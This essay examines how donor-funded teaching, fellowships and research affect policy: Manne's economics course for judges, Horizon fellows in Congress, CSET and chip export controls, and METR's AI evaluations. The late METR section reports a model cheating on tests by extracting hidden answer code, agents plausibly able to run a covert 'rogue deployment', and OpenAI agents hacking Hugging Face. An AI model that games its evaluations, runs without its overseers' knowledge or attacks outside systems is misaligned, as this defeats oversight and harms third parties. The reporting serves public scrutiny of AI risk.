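The centre paid for a beachside hotel and invited the judges' families, but the course was demanding, with classes six days a week that sometimes ran from 9 a.m. to 10 p.m. It initially lasted three weeks and was never shorter than two. By 1990, 40 per cent of federal judges had taken it. The Intercept (2018) called it effective indoctrination.

The teaching was less balanced than the list of lecturers, which included both Milton Friedman and the more liberal Paul Samuelson. A former director told Ash and colleagues that Samuelson usually talked about personal investing, while Orley Ashenfelter predicted wine quality from the weather and then held a tasting. George Priest, who taught there regularly, wrote that Manne kept the liberal economists to harmless topics. Armen Alchian, by contrast, told the judges he would refuse to use a magic capsule that cleaned all the air in Los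 Angeles, because poor residents of polluted districts would then have to pay higher rents.

Judges of both parties, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg, praised the course. Robert Carter, a trial judge who considered himself a social progressive, thought the economists had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy", but he credited them with teaching him to weigh the cost of a social good against its benefits.

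### Separating the course from the judges who took it

Such testimonials cannot settle whether the course changed any rulings, because judges who were already becoming more conservative might have been keener to attend. Ash and colleagues found that judges who never attended differed from future attenders in both their language and their rulings before the latter took the course. They therefore left the never-attenders out of their main comparison and compared attending judges with one another. They matched attendance records to about 200,000 appeal cases from 1970 to 2005 and about a million criminal sentences from 1992 to 2003. Their model is, in simplified form:

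outcome = judge's usual level + level for that court and year + γ × attended + error

"Attended" is 0 before a judge takes the course and 1 afterwards, so γ is the estimated effect. Suppose a judge votes against regulators in 40 per cent of cases before the course and 60 per cent after it. Over the same period, colleagues on her court who attended in other years go from 40 to 45 per cent. The estimate is then 15 percentage points.

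Courts assign most cases to judges at random, so judges who had taken the course should have received cases similar to those of other judges. Until the late 1980s the course also had more applicants than places, and late applicants had to wait for a later session, so the year a judge attended depended partly on luck. But the method cannot show how the course would have affected judges who never wanted to go. It also measures only short-run effects, because the judges in the comparison group eventually take the course too.

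The authors measured language with software that places words close together if they tend to appear in similar contexts. They then scored each opinion by its closeness to a list of terms such as "externality", "transaction costs" and "deterrence".

### What changed after the course

The main estimates below compare roughly the six years before and after attendance (five in the trial courts). The standard error measures how imprecise each estimate is, and an effect less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

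| Outcome | Estimated change | Standard error | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics language in appeal opinions | +0.36 standard deviations | 0.13 | 5,267 |
| Appeal votes against labour and environmental agencies | +15.7 percentage points | 6.7 | 2,639 |
| Conservative appeal votes, economics cases | +30.4 percentage points | 13.0 | 800 |
| Conservative appeal votes, other cases | +5.9 percentage points | 7.4 | 2,401 |
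| Prison sentence given, trial courts | +6.1 percentage points | 2.8 | 70,784 |

Graduates of the course wrote more like economists and ruled against regulators more often. The effect on language was largest before 1987, when the ideas were still new to most judges, and it disappears when the analysis covers judges' whole careers. The effect on regulatory votes persists over that longer period, at 17.2 points.

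The sentencing result is more surprising, since the course gave criminal law little emphasis. The increase was 8 points for non-drug offences and 4.7 points for drug offences, though the drug estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The authors connect the weaker drug result with Friedman's support for legalising drugs, but this is speculative because the two estimates are too imprecise to show a real difference.

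Manne had stressed antitrust to his corporate donors, but the study had only about 100 antitrust cases in its main period and found no clear effect in them. The donors may therefore have paid for changes they had not asked for, without getting a measurable change in antitrust, where they wanted one.

### How reliable the estimates are

A trend in judges' votes during the three years before they attended weakens the result on regulators in particular. The trend appears in three of the four main versions of the analysis. It disappears under several reasonable adjustments, but the authors accept that they cannot fully rule out that some judges signed up because they were already moving to the right.

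The results also depend on how the data are weighted. The main appeal-court estimates weight each judge's year equally, however many cases the judge heard. If every case is weighted equally instead, the short-run effect on regulatory votes falls from 15.7 points to slightly below zero, and the effect on language is no longer distinguishable from chance. The authors attribute this partly to lighter caseloads in the early years, when the course had most effect. When they add judges who never attended to the comparison group, the effect on language disappears, but the regulatory effect remains, at 10.4 points. The finding on prison sentences holds under both changes, though even there the authors cannot rule out some kinds of earlier trend.

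Ash, Chen and Naidu have also narrowed their claims. In an early draft (2017), they reported that economics language spread to the colleagues of judges who had taken the course. In a working paper (2022), they listed laxer antitrust enforcement among their findings. The abstract of the published article (2026) includes neither claim, and in later tests they found little evidence that the language spread between colleagues.

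They calculate that the course could account for 10 per cent of the rise in judicial conservatism from the mid-1970s to the early 2000s, but this figure, their most quotable, is also among their weakest. They multiply a long-run effect of 5 points on conservative votes in economics cases by the 40 per cent of judges who attended, which gives 2 points of a 20-point rise, but the standard error on the 5-point effect is 7 points. There is fairly good evidence that the course changed some decisions, but only poor evidence about how much of American law it changed.

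### Teaching a method without endorsing a bill

Even so, these results count against the claim that research funding is politically weak. The lecturers taught a general way of thinking and didn't ask for any particular ruling. If the estimates are roughly right, that was enough to change how judges treated federal agencies and whether some defendants went to prison. Few lobbyists could hope to reach an audience with as much power. Up to 2005, graduates of the course took part in 84,286 appeal decisions and wrote the lead opinion in 28,720, though most of those decisions would no doubt have been the same without the course.

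However, the donors mostly paid Manne for teaching. Becker published his paper on crime in 1968, and Richard Posner, the field's most prominent scholar, published his textbook in 1972, two years before Manne's centre opened. The centre brought existing ideas to officials who could use them at once, and fellowships that place AI specialists in government may do the same. A grant for a technical paper that no official reads cannot influence decisions in this way.

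Ash and colleagues also did not measure Olin's university programmes, which are closer to ordinary research funding. In 2008, Teles thought it was too early to judge Olin's fellowships for aspiring law professors, and that their effect was hard to separate from changes in legal culture. The university money may have made Manne's course look less effective than it was, because judges who never attended could learn economics elsewhere, including from law schools, some of which had Olin programmes. To the extent that donors paid for both the course and the university programmes, comparing judges who attended with those who didn't would miss part of the donors' total influence.

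### Judging research by its famous successes

People study Manne's course because it became famous, and it became famous because it seemed to work. It can show that funded ideas sometimes change what officials do, but not how often, and Weiss had good reason to think that most studies have no visible effect on policy. A fair estimate would need a list of funded programmes drawn up before anyone knew the results, including professorships and conferences now forgotten. Randomised studies of officials avoid the problem because researchers choose the comparison in advance. Examples of lobbying need the same caution, since campaigns that changed a law are easier to remember than those that did not.

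It is hard to say which part of the spending produced this success. *What Consequences Do Ideas Have*, a review of Teles's book, ranks academic law and economics as the least important of the conservative legal movement's three parts, behind public interest law firms and the Federalist Society, an association of conservative lawyers. *As If the Last 30 Years Never Happened*, an LPE Project article by two of the study's authors, disagrees at least about the judges, calling judicial training the "most profitable gambit" of the law-and-economics movement. Teles doubted that anyone but Manne would have built the movement's organisations. If he is right, much of the result depended on one unusual organiser, and another donor could not expect to repeat it just by spending the same amount.

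### Arguments that others could answer

This evidence does not settle whether the influence was legitimate. Its defenders can say that judges heard arguments and found them convincing. Ash and colleagues suggest that judges, as sceptical professionals, would have seen through openly biased teaching, and that economics persuaded them because its methods require a teacher to report what the analysis implies, even when it is unwelcome. On this account, a judge can learn something from a lecturer he knows to favour business. They did not test this explanation against a course in another subject.

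Appeals judges also have to give reasons in their opinions, which opposing lawyers can attack and the Supreme Court can reject. Scholars responded too. Douglas Baird, a law professor whom Teles interviewed, recalled critics replying to Posner that they were "only 80 percent wrong". Baird said that Posner never got things exactly right, but that people talked about law differently afterwards.

Critics of law and economics were free to reply, but they did not get an equal hearing. Duncan Kennedy belonged to critical legal studies, a left-wing school of legal scholars that attacked the economic analysis of law from the late 1970s. In *Law and Economics from the Perspective of CLS*, he wrote that the critique had little effect on its targets, although later work vindicated quite a few of its points. Kennedy is not a neutral source, and the critique may have failed to persuade because its arguments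 were weak. But his side had no course like the one that taught economics to almost half of the federal judges.

The judges who took Manne's course were influenced by more than argument. His centre kept sending them material and invitations afterwards, and Republican-appointed graduates became more likely to join the Federalist Society. The judges did not start using more statistical language, so they seem to have learned the concepts of economics without adopting the tools economists use to check them.

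The defence is more convincing for appeal rulings than for criminal sentences. A lawyer for an environmental agency could read an opinion based on economic reasoning and challenge it in the next case. But a defendant who went to prison because the judge's views on deterrence had changed might never learn that this was the reason, and so couldn't challenge it.

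## Horizon fellows and the training of government experts

A fellowship can place an expert in a government office for a year or more with outside funding, whereas the judges who took Manne's course returned to their courts within weeks. The most criticised fellowship programme in AI policy is run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit. Horizon recruits people who know about AI, biotechnology or other new technologies, trains them, and pays them while they work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.

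### How the fellowship works

Remco Zwetsloot, the political scientist who co-founded Horizon, got the idea at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank he had helped to launch. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that engineers with no policy experience were risky to hire, and that he had few training programmes to send them to (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023). CSET's main funder was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy incubated Zwetsloot's fellowship and gave almost $3 million for the 2022 class, and Horizon then became a separate nonprofit.

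Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reprints Horizon's announcement for the 2027 class. Applicants answer written questions, attend interviews, give references and do a short paid work test. They must know their technology but don't need a policy background. Those who succeed train part-time for about three months and then look for a host. Fellows decide which offices to approach, and Horizon introduces them and helps them prepare for interviews. Most fellows choose between several offers. Horizon pays their salaries, and the host supervises and directs their work.

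A standard fellow earns $130,000 a year, up from $105,000 in 2023, plus $20,000 for benefits and professional development. Junior fellows get $78,000 and can go only to think tanks. According to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, a job advertisement from early 2026, more than 80 fellows had taken full-time placements since 2022. Horizon says over 90 per cent of its alumni have moved into full-time jobs in policy and government. That figure is weak evidence of the fellowship's own effect, since applicants already want that kind of career.

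Horizon's dependence on its first donor is harder to establish. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, more than four times the $2.66 million Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. The largest 2024 gifts listed in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, came from National Philanthropic Trust ($7.5 million) and Vanguard Charitable ($3.4 million). Both manage accounts from which individual donors recommend grants, so these entries do not identify the original donors. Horizon says it refuses money from donors who appear to want particular policy outcomes.

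### What Politico found in the Senate

In October 2023, when the Senate was considering how to regulate AI, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the chief allies of then-Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed requiring companies to have a licence to develop advanced AI. His fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for two congressional committees and for the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

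Some critics objected to the cause. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on human extinction would draw lawmakers' attention away from the bias, misinformation and loss of privacy that AI systems were already causing. She also thought licensing would entrench the largest developers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, worried that Congress would legislate on AI only once before losing interest, so any issue left out would wait a long time.

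Others objected to the funding arrangement itself. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying the fellows through Horizon obscured where they came from, and he asked for full disclosure.

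Zwetsloot replied that the programme pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks and did not steer fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said it had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows. He dismissed the idea of a financial motive and argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than their smaller rivals. Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy.

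The denial about screening is somewhat at odds with an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document, which said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. But the document also said candidates did not need to hold any particular worldview, and some fellows have since published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

Politico has strong evidence of who paid the fellows and where they worked, but little evidence of what they changed. Photographs showed two of them at a closed Senate meeting on AI, and Open Philanthropy said on a web page that fellows would help draft legislation. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow had worked on licensing. Heinrich's office said senior aides supervised its fellow, and Young's said its biosecurity fellow had little to do with AI policy. An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said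 its fellow, whom it later hired, had worked largely on an existing science and semiconductor law. Congress has not enacted the licensing regime that worried Raji.

### The same arrangement with company money

Two months later, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) described a similar programme with different donors. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had been placing scientists in government for 50 years, mostly with money from the federal government, science foundations and nonprofits. In July 2023 Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising Microsoft and OpenAI, suggested to the head of AAAS that it quickly send AI specialists to Congress. He then asked friends at technology companies to contribute.

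AAAS recruited six fellows within about two months, and they started in Senate offices that October. Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows, each took one of the six. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 per cent of the money, and Horizon gave $150,000. AAAS said that the companies had no say in choosing the fellows or their offices, much as Horizon had said of Open Philanthropy.

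Stretton objected again, asking how people would feel if large banks paid for staff on the Banking Committee. His objection applies to any donor with a stake in the law, and he applied it to both Horizon's programme and the companies'. But Raji's complaint about extinction risk would not apply if Horizon's fellows held different views. A reader who objects to only one of the programmes is probably reacting to its cause.

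TechCongress, the other programme that both Zwetsloot and Levine cited in their defence, began with money from the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman but later gave up corporate funding. Its founder, Travis Moore, considers it a warning sign if an applicant wants to work only on AI. TechCongress had placed 140 people by February 2026, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). It is not entirely separate from Horizon, which has given it a total of $240,000, according to Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE*, a profile written for grant-seekers.

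| Programme | Main sources of money | Who selects fellows | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Open Philanthropy at first; Good Ventures gave $11.8 million in 2023 | Horizon | Mostly AI and biotechnology |
| AAAS AI cohort (2023) | Five AI companies, about 35 per cent; foundations, nonprofits and individuals, the rest | AAAS | AI |
| TechCongress | Hoffman at first; later foundations such as Knight and Ford | TechCongress | Technology in general |

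In all three, donors have no formal say over a fellow's daily work, but in the first two their money goes to a subject they care about. The AAAS programme has outlasted the emergency that prompted it. Vanderbilt University (2025) announced that scientists could apply directly to the AI cohort, and AAAS (2026) counted six cohort members among the 2025 class's fellows in Congress.

Other groups teach existing congressional staff. R Street Institute's *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* advertises a six-week course for aides that looks at AI "through a market-oriented lens". Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that a technology industry nonprofit flew a dozen aides to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws. Such a trip gives the companies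 a more direct chance to argue for a measure than a salary paid through AAAS does.

### CSET and the controls on chip exports

A single grant to CSET can fund both research and the training of future officials. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and $42 million more in 2021. CSET says it alone decides what to study and recommend.

One of CSET's early subjects was the supply chain for semiconductors, the chips that AI systems run on. Only a few companies, mainly in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, make the machines needed to manufacture advanced chips. Saif Khan, a CSET research fellow, argued in early 2021 that these countries should coordinate controls on selling such machines to China. Chip factories cost billions of dollars and take years to equip, so a few governments can slow a rival down by restricting sales of the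 machines.

Several CSET staff joined the Biden administration. Jason Matheny, the founding director, oversaw policy on technology and national security at the White House. Tarun Chhabra, a senior fellow, became the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security, and Khan later worked there too. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips.

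The grants, research, appointments and rule are all public, but the research's influence on the rule is inferred. The inference is reasonable because people who had studied the machines were working close to the decision. However, their job titles don't show what they argued for or whether their colleagues already agreed. Matheny left the White House to run RAND a few months before the rule came out.

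There were many other pressures for tighter chip controls. The first Trump administration had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from chips made with American technology, restricted sales to China's largest chipmaker, and pressed the Dutch government to withhold the most advanced chipmaking machines. Officials in both parties feared that China would use AI for military purposes. In March 2021 a national commission on AI, which Congress had set up, recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Matheny was a member of the commission, though, so its recommendation is not fully independent evidence.

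Some further restriction was therefore likely without CSET. CSET more plausibly influenced the design of the controls, such as which machines to cover and which allies to approach, where officials needed the kind of ready solution that Kingdon described. Even that would be a large political consequence for a think tank. Establishing it would require dated drafts of the rule or testimony from the people who wrote it. The Washington Examiner does report that Matheny, an interested party, told a RAND meeting that its analyses had informed the 2023 tightening of the controls.

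Horizon fellows have since worked on the same policy. One supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Another researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that writes them. Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow before he introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The bill would have given American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape it. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final law. Banks may have wanted a technical fellow because he already planned to work on China and chips, in which case the fellow's presence would explain little about why he introduced the bill.

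### Consent by the office and choice by the donor

The strongest argument for Horizon is that without its fellows, congressional offices might turn to companies for technical advice. Moore founded TechCongress after struggling, as a congressional aide, with a complicated cybersecurity bill. Nobody in Congress could answer his questions, so he asked a large technology company, which made him deeply uncomfortable. A fellow paid by a foundation may give more independent advice than a company's lobbyist.

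Congress had its own source of advice, the Office of Technology Assessment, until it closed the office in 1995. The office produced about 750 reports in 23 years under a politically balanced board of legislators. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* puts the office's final annual cost at $22 million, or about $45 million in today's money. The Government Accountability Office now has a technology assessment team of more than 100, but Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute calls it only "better than nothing".

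In October 2026, *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is* (Irwin, 2026) reported that apparently no member of the House directly employed anyone to work solely on AI. Representative Nathaniel Moran was about to become the first to do so. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, by the journalist Max Moran (2026), calls for Congress to rebuild its own technical staff. Zwetsloot agrees that government needs permanent expertise and has said he hopes fellowships like his will one day be unnecessary.

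Offices also take fellows voluntarily, and a senator can ignore a fellow's advice. The Washington Examiner counted nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices among Horizon's hosts, a mix that would be unusual for a partisan operation. In September 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) described the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism, the movement with which Moskovitz has publicly identified. Horizon was nevertheless advertising placements in federal agencies for the following year.

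A donor who funds a specialist with an office's consent isn't coercing anyone, but can still have a good deal of influence. Imagine a senator's office that could use both a specialist in AI and biological weapons and a specialist in racial bias in hiring software, but can't afford either. A donor offers to pay for the first, and nobody offers to pay for the second. The office accepts, chooses a good candidate and directs her honestly. A year later, its staff know far more about biological weapons than about hiring software, and its bills will probably reflect that. Although the donor has asked for nothing, he has helped set the office's agenda by affecting which problems it is equipped to notice.

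The fellowship also resembles the legislative subsidy that Hall and Deardorff described. A fellow gives an office some 2,000 hours of skilled work a year, more than most lobbyists could offer, and the office uses them on a subject it already cares about. But a lobbyist can withdraw his help if the legislator changes her mind, whereas a Horizon fellow is supposed to keep doing what the office asks. That is a real protection, though a fellow who hopes to work later at one of the many think tanks Open Philanthropy supports may not want to offend the funder.

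The fellowship is also cheap compared with corporate lobbying. Five technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022 (Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). At current pay rates, the $3 million Open Philanthropy set aside for the first class would pay 20 standard fellows for a year, not counting Horizon's own costs. If even a few of them influenced policy, the influence per dollar could be high.

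Horizon's supporters tend to believe that its fellows matter. In *Doing Big Things in Policy*, Schneider introduces an interview with Zwetsloot and Kumar Garg, whose organisation helps donors fund science and technology. The introduction presents ambitious, mission-driven people as the real bottleneck to achieving policy goals. A donor who finds that persuasive has a good reason to fund Horizon, but can't also say that funding training is politically minor.

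### What would show that fellows change decisions

A count of bills from offices with fellows would mislead, because offices keen on AI are more likely both to want a fellow and to write AI bills. A fairer comparison, in principle, would be with offices that wanted a fellow and didn't get one, which must exist because most Horizon fellows turn down at least one offer. Suppose that hosts introduced two AI bills a year before their fellows arrived and five afterwards, while the offices that missed out went from two to four. The fellows would then account for one extra bill a year, and growing interest in AI for the other two. This comparison could still overstate the fellows' effect, because fellows may choose the offices where they expect to get most done. Assigning fellows to willing offices by lottery would remove that problem.

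Testing Raji's claim would instead require comparing Horizon's hosts with similar offices that had TechCongress fellows. If both groups produced more AI bills but only Horizon's hosts turned towards catastrophic risk, the donor's choice of expert would be the likely reason. But with about 15 congressional offices hosting Horizon fellows, only a very large difference could be distinguished from chance.

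There appears to be no such study of Horizon. The available evidence is mostly testimony. Victoria Houed, a TechCongress fellow in the House Speaker's office, told Roll Call that she had worked on a broadband bill and helped to write an antitrust report. Her account shows that fellows do legislative work, but not that the report would have been different without her. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Founders Pledge's evaluation for donors, drew on interviews with fellows and people in the policy world. Founders Pledge recommended Horizon but thought it was too early to judge confidently its effect on fellows' careers, let alone on policy.

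The careers that Horizon fellows go on to have may matter more than their placements. Kosar points out that technology fellows usually leave Congress within a year or two, too soon to build lasting expertise there. All the fellows Founders Pledge interviewed said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. If that is true of most fellows, the program's main political effect will come from decisions they make years later as officials.

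## METR and the political use of AI evaluations

The specialists Horizon places in government need to know what AI systems can do, and they learn some of this from outside groups that test the systems. The best known is METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. According to METR's *Updates* page, it began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate nonprofit in late 2023. METR says it studies AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them.

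METR also says it wants its findings to affect decisions, "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes". It is therefore a good test of whether a donor who funds measurement has stayed out of politics.

### Who pays METR

METR is funded mainly by donations. Its first large-scale funding came through the Audacious Project, an initiative housed at TED. METR also lists as donors the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. It has received other donations on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn backs. Coefficient Giving is not on METR's list of donors, but the list is incomplete. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

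METR has not accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones. It does accept access to the companies' models and large amounts of free use. Barnes, METR's founder, explains that it has to compete with those companies on pay because it must hire people who might otherwise work for them. With high salaries to pay and no industry money, METR depends heavily on philanthropy.

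### What a time horizon measures

METR's best-known measure is the 50 per cent time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the procedure. METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, records how consistently the model finishes each one, and calculates the length of task it can complete half the time. In simplified form:

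chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and k is 1, the model has an 80 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task, 50 per cent for a four-hour task and 20 per cent for a 16-hour task. A model with a four-hour horizon would therefore fail half of four-hour tasks, so the horizon doesn't mean it can replace a worker for that long.

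Someone has to decide which danger to study before designing a measure like this. Whether AI can complete long software tasks matters a great deal to people who fear that it will automate its own development or escape human control, but much less to Deborah Raji, who worries about bias and lost privacy. A donor who funds research on time horizons, and not tests of hiring software, influences which risks officials will have numbers for, whatever the results.

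METR also chooses which tasks to test. It uses software tasks that a computer can score, but METR (2025) found that many readers took its original result as a claim about all tasks, and wished its blog post had been clearer about the limits. In early 2026 METR added longer tasks and dropped some flawed ones. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, put the growth in horizons on the revised test at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Over three years, a one-hour horizon would grow to 27 hours at the slower rate and 1,000 hours at the faster one. The two rates cover different periods, so progress may have sped up, but an official who sees only the faster rate can't tell how much of the change comes from the new tasks.

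### One model with three time horizons

In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) reported how the estimate changed with the treatment of these attempts:

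| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

An invented example shows why the effect can be so large. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40 per cent, which suggests a horizon below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80 per cent. Excluding the four cheating attempts leaves four successes in six, or 67 per cent. Both of these higher rates suggest a horizon above 16 hours, even though the model's behaviour is the same.

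There are good reasons to count cheating as either failure or success. An employer who wants honest work should count it as failure. Someone who fears what a model might achieve by any available means could reasonably count at least some of it as success, because finding a flaw in the test also takes skill. A campaigner could therefore correctly quote a horizon of 270 hours while a company correctly quoted 11.3. If a law required extra precautions above 50 hours, the choice of how to count cheating would decide whether the law applied.

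METR endorsed none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. It also judged that the model did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, so it was applying OpenAI's standard for what would count as alarming. METR also thinks the wording of a test's instructions can change how often a model cheats.

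OpenAI also had some control over publication. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says this review was a check for confidential information and changed none of its conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The proposed test of the funder's control misses this problem because OpenAI was not the funder.

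Once a result is public, other people decide how to use it. METR got access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for donors, summarises the report's conclusion that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* retold the findings to a general audience under headings such as "Means" and "Motive". This is close to what Weiss meant by research as ammunition, although some of the courtroom terms came from METR.

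### How a 2023 proposal spread into rules

METR's clearest influence on regulation may come from an idea, the responsible scaling policy, rather than a measurement. It published a post on these policies on 26 September 2023, while it was still called ARC Evals. Under such a policy, a developer names in advance the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, tests for them, and commits to precautions if they appear. For example, a developer might promise that if a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, it will protect the model against theft by a foreign government before developing it further. These plans are now generally called safety frameworks.

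Anthropic published its own policy a week before the post and credited METR's broader framework with inspiring its approach. METR says many developers have since adopted policies that build on the idea. By February 2025, its list of companies with published policies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR has continued to help companies develop such policies.

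Governments took up similar plans quickly. Before its AI summit in November 2023, the British government encouraged companies to adopt "responsible capability scaling," among other practices. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at the AI summit in Seoul to publish frameworks with thresholds for severe risks. The European Union's code of practice, finished in July 2025, offers developers of the most capable models a way to comply with the EU's AI Act that includes writing and applying a framework. California's SB 53 then required large developers to publish one, and New York passed a similar law.

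| Step | Evidence of METR's part | Others who pushed |
|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks, from 2023 | Direct: Anthropic's acknowledgement and METR's help with drafting | The companies and the British government |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Inferred from the similar idea and the order of events | The British and South Korean governments |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Inferred; METR's advice to the AI Office does not show that it shaped the code | EU legislators and the independent experts who drafted the code |
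| State laws, from 2025 | Inferred from similar content | State legislators and advocacy groups |

METR has also advised the US government. Its index lists comments to several federal agencies from 2023 onwards. In March 2025 METR advised the White House to prepare possible rules "as future circumstances may warrant", including mandatory outside oversight of safety plans above a certain scale. This was mild, conditional advocacy. Because METR addressed it to the executive branch, it would generally fall outside the tax definition of lobbying.

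Governments would probably have asked AI developers for something even without METR's post. Senator Blumenthal, for instance, wanted licences. METR more plausibly affected the form of the rules, by making it normal for companies to write their own thresholds and answer for keeping to them. In Kingdon's terms, it had a solution ready. The political effect may have been large without favouring stricter regulation, since companies would generally rather publish their own plans than apply for licences.

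### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI called in METR and Redwood Research after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. On 26 August, the two outside organisations published a 91-page report on the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI published its own 37-page account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited the outside analysis to events between 7 and 13 July.

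beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reprints the opening of the report. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood employee under contract to METR, over six days at OpenAI. They said that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

Redwood's main donor is much easier to identify than METR's. Stan writes that Redwood runs on its grant from Coefficient Giving. The Stanford Review, a student publication, also names the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Institute and the FTX Future Fund among Redwood's largest donors. The FTX Future Fund belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried's failed cryptocurrency business.

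Legislators acted before the investigators had reported. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the attack. According to The Stanford Review, Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days later and cited the attack. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended version of his FRONTIER Act the same day. On 28 July, about 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling on the government to slow the automation of AI development.

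The METR and Redwood report came about a month after all three, so it can't have caused any of them. Rep. Ted Lieu continued to base the case for his bill on the companies' disclosures. On 6 August, his office argued in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) that a person who did what the agents did would have committed a felony.

However, Redwood entered the political debate before the joint report. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, cited an early Redwood post about the attack in the notes to its 29 July letter to Congress. After the report came out, the investigators had direct access to senators. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported that Cotra would address a private, bipartisan briefing on 16 September. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony about the incident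 on 30 September.

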